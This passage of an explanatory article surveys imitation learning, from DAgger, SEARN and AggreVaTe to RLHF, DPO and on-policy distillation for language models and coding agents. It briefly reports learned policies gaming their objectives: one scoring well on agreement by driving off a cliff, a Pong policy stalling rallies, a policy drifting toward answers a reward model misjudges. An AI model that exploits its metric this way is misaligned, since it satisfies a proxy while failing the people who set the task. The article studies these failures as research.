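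The cloned policy's main failure was that it often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, unable to get over it. The planner always jumped from a good distance away, so its recordings contained no example of getting unstuck. The iterative methods also led Mario to get stuck, but their training data then included the action the planner would take from there.

The handwriting test was another structured prediction task. The program read about 6,600 words letter by letter, using its prediction for each letter to help predict the next.

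| Training method | Characters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter read separately | 82% |
| Supervised training with the correct previous letter | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the program's own previous guess | 85.5% |

On the handwriting test, SEARN did about as well as DAgger when it relied heavily on its newest classifier. Ross and colleagues suggest this is because a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, which makes the process less unstable than driving. So only the Mario test supports choosing DAgger over SEARN, while all three tests support choosing it over plain cloning.

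### When some mistakes matter more

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe how this could favor a policy that immediately drives off a cliff road. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert can only go straight on, which is very easy to imitate, so the policy could score well on agreement.

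Their method, AggreVaTe, uses the cost of the expert's recovery instead. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries an action, then the expert takes over until the end. The total cost from that moment on is the training signal, so an action gets a low cost if the expert can still recover and a high one if a crash is inevitable. SEARN also used costs this way, but its original form lets the current policy finish the task instead of the expert. Ross and Bagnell point out that most people who ran SEARN used the expert's costs as an approximation, and their analysis helps justify doing so.

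The information is slow to collect if the expert has to demonstrate each recovery, because a whole run of the task then yields only one example. It can also overestimate how well the learner will do. Suppose the expert takes a short road with a drop on each side, and no policy the learner can represent can stay on it. A longer road is safe, but the expert's costs are lower on the short one. AggreVaTe may then train a learner that takes the short road and eventually falls off.

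Retraining on all past data also becomes slow with large neural networks. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) made the method differentiable in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, so each round requires only a gradient step. The step makes actions more likely if the expert would perform well from then on, and makes other actions less likely. They applied it to simulated robots and to parsing the grammatical structure of sentences from images.

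A policy trained this way can outperform its teacher. If the expert habitually takes the slower turn at a junction, the learner can try the other turn, let the expert finish the route, and find that it takes less time. Sun and colleagues also constructed a problem in which imitation needs exponentially fewer samples than any reinforcement learning algorithm. That advantage depends on accurate recovery costs, which reinforcement learning has to discover by trial and error.

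### Forecasts and captions

Forecasting models drift in the same way, but often nobody can correct them. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues give the example of an inverted helicopter in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*. Putting a real machine into every state a model wrongly predicts would be expensive or dangerous, and some predicted states are physically impossible, so Venkatraman's method, Data as Demonstrator, takes its corrections from the original recording. Like DAgger, it adds them to the dataset and retrains. The proof that one of the resulting models does well on its own predictions comes directly from DAgger.

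They tested Data as Demonstrator on a toy slot car going round a track. Standard fitting produced a model whose largest growth factor was 1.0122 per step, which multiplies an error about 38 times over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator reduced the factor to 0.9986, and the average error at 300 steps fell from 0.541 to 0.029. On a second slot-car recording, where the standard model was already stable, the error fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079, and the standard model was better at some shorter horizons. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to systems that respond to a controller's commands, including physical robots.

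*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues at Google (2015), addressed the same problem in text generation. Networks that wrote image captions learned to predict each word from the correct previous words, but in use they had only the words they had generated. Before each word during training, scheduled sampling randomly chooses whether to give the network the correct previous word or one it generated itself. The share of correct words falls as training goes on, much as β does in DAgger.

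The method raised the score on CIDEr, a standard captioning metric, from 89.5 to 92.1, and it helped the team win a 2015 captioning competition. Replacing words with random ones instead of the network's own output gave a score of 90.9, so about half of the gain may have come from training on noisy input alone. Training entirely on the network's own words cut the score to 49.7. The improvement was larger in speech recognition, where the share of misclassified sound frames fell from 46 per cent to 34.5 per cent.

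Bengio and colleagues discuss SEARN at some length and cite DAgger and Data as Demonstrator as related ideas, so they knew the group's work, but the citations do not establish that they started from it. Their method also lacks an expert who responds to what the learner did, which is central to DAgger. If the recorded caption is "a dog runs" and the network writes "a brown", the target for the next word is still "runs". Data as Demonstrator has a similar weakness, since the recorded next value is not what the real system would do from the wrongly predicted state. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) notes that the original procedure has to generate words one after another, which slows training on parallel hardware.

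### The expert's workload

In 2013, Ross, Bagnell and colleagues used DAgger to train a small drone to fly between trees in a forest, using a single cheap camera and corrections from a human pilot. This kind of training is hard for the expert, because in steps 3 and 4 the pilot has to give the right command for a machine that may be executing a different one, without feeling the effect of the correction. A poor early policy can also damage a real drone, a risk that doesn't arise with a kart in a game.

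One way around this is to train in simulation with a program as the teacher. Mario's planner was an early example of a teacher with privileged information, which the learner will not have when it acts alone. Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot this way in 2020. In simulation, a teacher policy had access to the shape and friction of the ground, and it labelled situations reached by a student that had only the robot's internal sensors. Fatigue doesn't limit such a teacher, so it can label millions of situations. But it may choose actions that make sense only with its extra information, which is the narrow-road problem again.

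Another answer is to let people intervene only when they see a need. In human-gated DAgger, which Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, the expert watches, takes over when the learner is getting into trouble and hands control back afterwards. The expert can act naturally and see the effects of each correction, but someone still has to keep watching. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence used such takeovers, along with demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, to train the robot-control model π*0.6. Because the company combined the corrections with reinforcement learning, the model's performance does not isolate the effect of the corrections.

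### When copying may be enough

The expert's time is expensive, so it matters whether interaction is necessary. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra argued in 2024 that behavioural cloning can avoid the horizon penalty. The T²ε bound holds the error rate ε fixed as the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more decisions to learn from. If one policy makes all the decisions, n demonstrations of length T supply nT examples, and ε can fall roughly in proportion to 1/(nT). The extra cost T²ε then grows like T/n, which is linear in the horizon rather than quadratic. If the total cost has a fixed limit regardless of the task's length, the dependence on T disappears.

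Their argument is consistent with the 2010 theorem because it adds assumptions about where ε comes from. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy, and it trains with the log loss, which rewards giving high probability to the expert's recorded actions. The kart's learner probably fails the first condition, since a linear function of a few hundred pixels is unlikely to match a person's steering everywhere. More laps would then not drive ε to zero, yet DAgger found a linear function that kept the kart on the track.

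Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that both of these analyses of cloning require the learner to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for choosing a word or pressing a button, but a steering angle is a real number, and a learner can come extremely close to the right one every time without ever matching it. Its error rate is then 100 per cent, and the bounds are useless.

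Small errors can still compound when they are measured by how far the learner's action is from the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in some tasks the effect of these errors grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power T, where T is the number of decisions, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learner's policy is. That growth is a factor of about 130 over 100 decisions and 17,000 over 200. The systems in these tasks are stable both when left alone and under the expert's control, so disturbances die away. But the demonstrations fit two different systems, each with its own expert, and each expert's policy would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, simple policy that copies the demonstrations well fails badly in at least one of the two systems.

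The theorem applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. It assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to actions, and that its policy is smooth, depends only on the current state and uses the same randomness everywhere. The theorem describes worst cases, but in one of Foster, Block and Misra's experiments, where cloning controlled a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the normalised loss did not grow with the horizon.

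Relaxing the restrictions on the policy can help. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, errors compounded less with action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions before looking again. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, also reduced the compounding. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations make even plain cloning safe, provided the expert keeps the system stable. But if the system may be unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

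Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, find that chunking and more exploratory demonstrations each prevent the exponential growth under different conditions. An expert can explore by demonstrating with small disturbances added, so that the recordings include recoveries. These recordings provide some of the information that DAgger gets from the learner's mistakes, without anyone having to watch the learner make them.

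## Use of the methods in self-driving and language models

In two posts on Aurora's website in July 2024, Bagnell described how the company uses this research. In *AI Alignment* (2024), he defined alignment as "the AI does what we want it to do". For Aurora's self-driving trucks, that means driving safely and enough like a human that other road users can predict what the trucks will do.

Aurora's self-driving system, the Aurora Driver, first proposes many paths that the truck could physically drive. It then scores each path, starts to follow the highest-scoring one, and repeats this many times a second. Engineers write some scoring rules by hand, such as one against leaving the roadway. Many of these rules cover events so rare that expert drivers may never have met them, like a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. But most of the scoring comes from data. Aurora fits a reward function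 that makes the recorded driving of human experts as probable as possible, and Bagnell names maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and LEARCH as the core techniques. Where demonstrations are missing or uninformative, people label simulated tests instead.

In *AI Transparency* (2024), Bagnell lists DAgger, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning among the techniques that research groups are adopting, and writes that Aurora has used this approach on the road for years. Neither post explains how Aurora collects corrections for DAgger or reports how much each technique contributes. Because both posts are a company's account of its own product, they are good evidence of which methods Aurora's chief scientist considers important, but not of how well those methods work.

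Bagnell also makes an analogy to language models, in which a candidate path corresponds to the next word and the scene around the truck corresponds to the prompt. He writes that the first method for learning a reward from preferences and planning with it was developed to choose paths over terrain, and that the technique is now often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers who scaled RLHF up to deep neural networks named different predecessors.

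### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF fits a reward model to human preferences and then trains a policy to score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it for behaviour that people can recognise but not easily demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict rewards from these choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the predictions. The backflip took about an hour of human feedback.

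To turn choices into rewards, the researchers assumed that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the clips' total rewards. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is e/(e + 1), or 0.73, the same split as for Ziebart's two routes whose costs differed by 1. Christiano and colleagues took the formula from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and they liken it to the Elo ratings that predict the results of chess games. They also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

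Christiano and colleagues ran into a version of the problem that DAgger addresses. When the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training, it was unreliable in the situations the policy reached later. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored, so rallies went on indefinitely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

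With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt. The policy starts as a copy of an already fine-tuned model, the reference policy, and training penalises it for moving too far away. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards text that the reward model scores badly wrong, or give the same high-scoring answer every time. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy π maximises the average of

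r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with DAgger's mixing parameter. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy gives every answer the same probability and β is 1, this is Ziebart's formula for paths, with reward in place of negative cost.

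Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the better one's reward is higher by 1. If the reference policy gives them equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time. If the reference policy picks it only 10 per cent of the time, training raises that to 23 per cent, or to 45 per cent if β is halved, which weakens the penalty.

### Training without a separate reward model

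Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to give the reward for which a policy is optimal:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too much computation. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between their rewards. The policy's own probabilities then predict which answer a person will prefer, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the recorded choices.

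For example, suppose β is 1 and training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by e, or about 2.72, compared with the reference policy. The implied reward gap is then 1, and the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.73. Further training would widen the gap. The training needs only a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no newly generated answers.

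Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a model trained with a standard form of RLHF.

### Where the ideas came from

The 2017 RLHF paper cites nothing by Bagnell, Ratliff, Ziebart or Ross. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. They do mention guided cost learning, which builds on Ziebart's method, as another example of scaling up reward learning.

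In 2006, two years before Ziebart's paper, the control theorist Emanuel Todorov showed that control problems with a KL penalty have solutions of this exponential form. Natasha Jaques and colleagues later used KL control to train neural networks that generate sequences such as melodies. Rafailov and colleagues attribute DPO's exponential solution to earlier work and relate their analysis to "control as inference", which treats choosing actions as a problem in probability.

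The clearest acknowledgement of Ziebart came a year later in *From r to Q* (2024), where Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues write that their analysis of DPO "builds on foundational knowledge in maximum entropy RL", citing Ziebart's thesis. They also cite the 2008 paper for inverse reinforcement learning. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference policy, from maximum entropy reinforcement learning. SimPO had already worked well in practice without such a theory.

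### Preference training by Bagnell's former students

Wen Sun and Gokul Swamy have worked directly on preference training, often with Bagnell. Their 2024 algorithm REBEL, developed with Zhaolin Gao and others, replaces the more complicated reinforcement learning step with regression. It adjusts the policy until the change in its relative probabilities for two answers matches the difference in their rewards. Another 2024 paper, led by Yuda Song, proved that methods such as DPO need a dataset with fuller coverage of the possible answers than RLHF needs. Swamy has also questioned the Bradley–Terry formula, because no set of rewards can explain the choices of a group of raters that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

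In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury, Sun, Wu and Bagnell (2025) asked why RLHF tends to outperform DPO. RLHF first compresses the human comparisons into a reward model, which can only lose information. It then generates new answers, but the reward model labels them, so they add no new human judgements. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well.

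The researchers proved that the two methods give the same policy under idealised conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, where a policy's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. The reward model that best fits the comparisons is then the log-probability of some policy, and reinforcement learning recovers that policy. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation, and the version with a reference policy also requires that the model can represent the best-fitting policies.

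Their experiments came close to these conditions but gave a different result. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, with DPO as the optimiser for both approaches. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same human comparisons. In the offline version, DPO trained the policy on those comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training scored 10 to 12 percentage points higher. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human data.

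Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations.

| Possible explanation | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers carry extra information | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference | The gap remained when both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra answers make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripling the training set barely helped |
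| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the data came from a single policy |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. The comparisons are enough to train a fairly simple judge, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple judges, while DPO has to search among all policies. Treating DPO's policy as a reward model doesn't avoid the harder problem of learning to write, because the probability of each word has to account for everything that could follow it. Ng and Russell argued for inverse reinforcement learning on the same basis, that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it.

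If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested two such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point. In the second, they replaced human preferences with a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. Judging perfectly by this score requires having the human-written summary for every post, and a model that had those summaries could copy them. Online training gave no improvement in this case.

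The two-word test is weaker evidence than it looks, because such short summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. The word-matching test doesn't have this problem, since another round of offline DPO still raised the score slightly. If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish with enough human data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest they had too little data to reach that point. All the main experiments concern summarisation, and the researchers say only that their explanation has survived attempts to disprove it.

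They also doubt that the usual argument for DAgger, that the learner practises recovering from its mistakes, applies to text generation. A language model cannot delete a bad opening sentence, so without some way to backtrack it has little opportunity to recover.

### Correcting a language model's own output

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own outputs, using feedback from a stronger teacher model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. In the common version, the training signal for a token is the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the natural logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely.

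On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single score for the whole answer. Developers have used it to train Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. As in DAgger, the learner gets feedback on situations it has reached, and recent papers on the method cite Ross, Gordon and Bagnell for this idea. But DAgger records what the expert would have done and keeps all the earlier data, while on-policy distillation usually scores what the student did and discards each answer after using it.

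In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger itself to models that fix software bugs. The students were Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. As in the original algorithm, student and teacher shared control turn by turn. Each turn was an action such as searching files, editing code or running a test. The researchers tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

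| Training method | 4B student: issues solved | 8B student: issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavioural cloning of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. The researchers could run only 466 of the benchmark's 500 issues, so these margins are about 18 and 17 issues, and chance could account for some of the difference. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because that method trained on 293 tasks while DAgger had 2,338 available. The method in the fifth row hands control from student to teacher as AggreVaTe does, but it trains on the teacher's actions rather than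 on how well the teacher recovers.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With behavioural cloning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is direct evidence of covariate shift in cloning, and it supports their argument that the student needs to see how the teacher recovers from the student's mistakes.

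That argument is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' doubt, because the tasks are different. A software agent that edits the wrong file can undo the change, read the error message and try another file, while a model writing a short summary can't do any of these. Models that reason at length before answering are in between, since they can't erase a wrong step but can reject it in the next sentence.

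A weak student may get so far off track that feedback on its own actions is little help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026), using ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for simulated science tasks. Their student succeeded in 0.12 per cent of attempts before training and in none after on-policy distillation. When the student instead learned from what the teacher did after taking over partway through each attempt, its success rate rose to 7.5 per cent, about half the teacher's own rate of 15.6 per cent.

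On-policy distillation can also fail even when the student appears to agree with its teacher. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) traced one such failure to the student and teacher using different special tokens to mark the end of an answer. Training made the student's end token less likely because the teacher hardly ever used it. But the student almost never produced the teacher's end token, so training had almost no chance to make that token more likely. The student's answers grew longer and more repetitive, but its agreement with the teacher stayed high because the teacher was also more likely to repeat itself when continuing already repetitive text.

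Matching the two end tokens fixed this failure. To address the more general problem, Zhang and colleagues trained the student directly on the teacher's preferred tokens wherever the student gave them too little probability. That raised average accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation. This change also makes the method more like DAgger, which teaches the expert's action whether or not the learner would have tried it. But no form of correction works well if the teacher is unreliable in the situations the student reaches, as it was after the text began to repeat.
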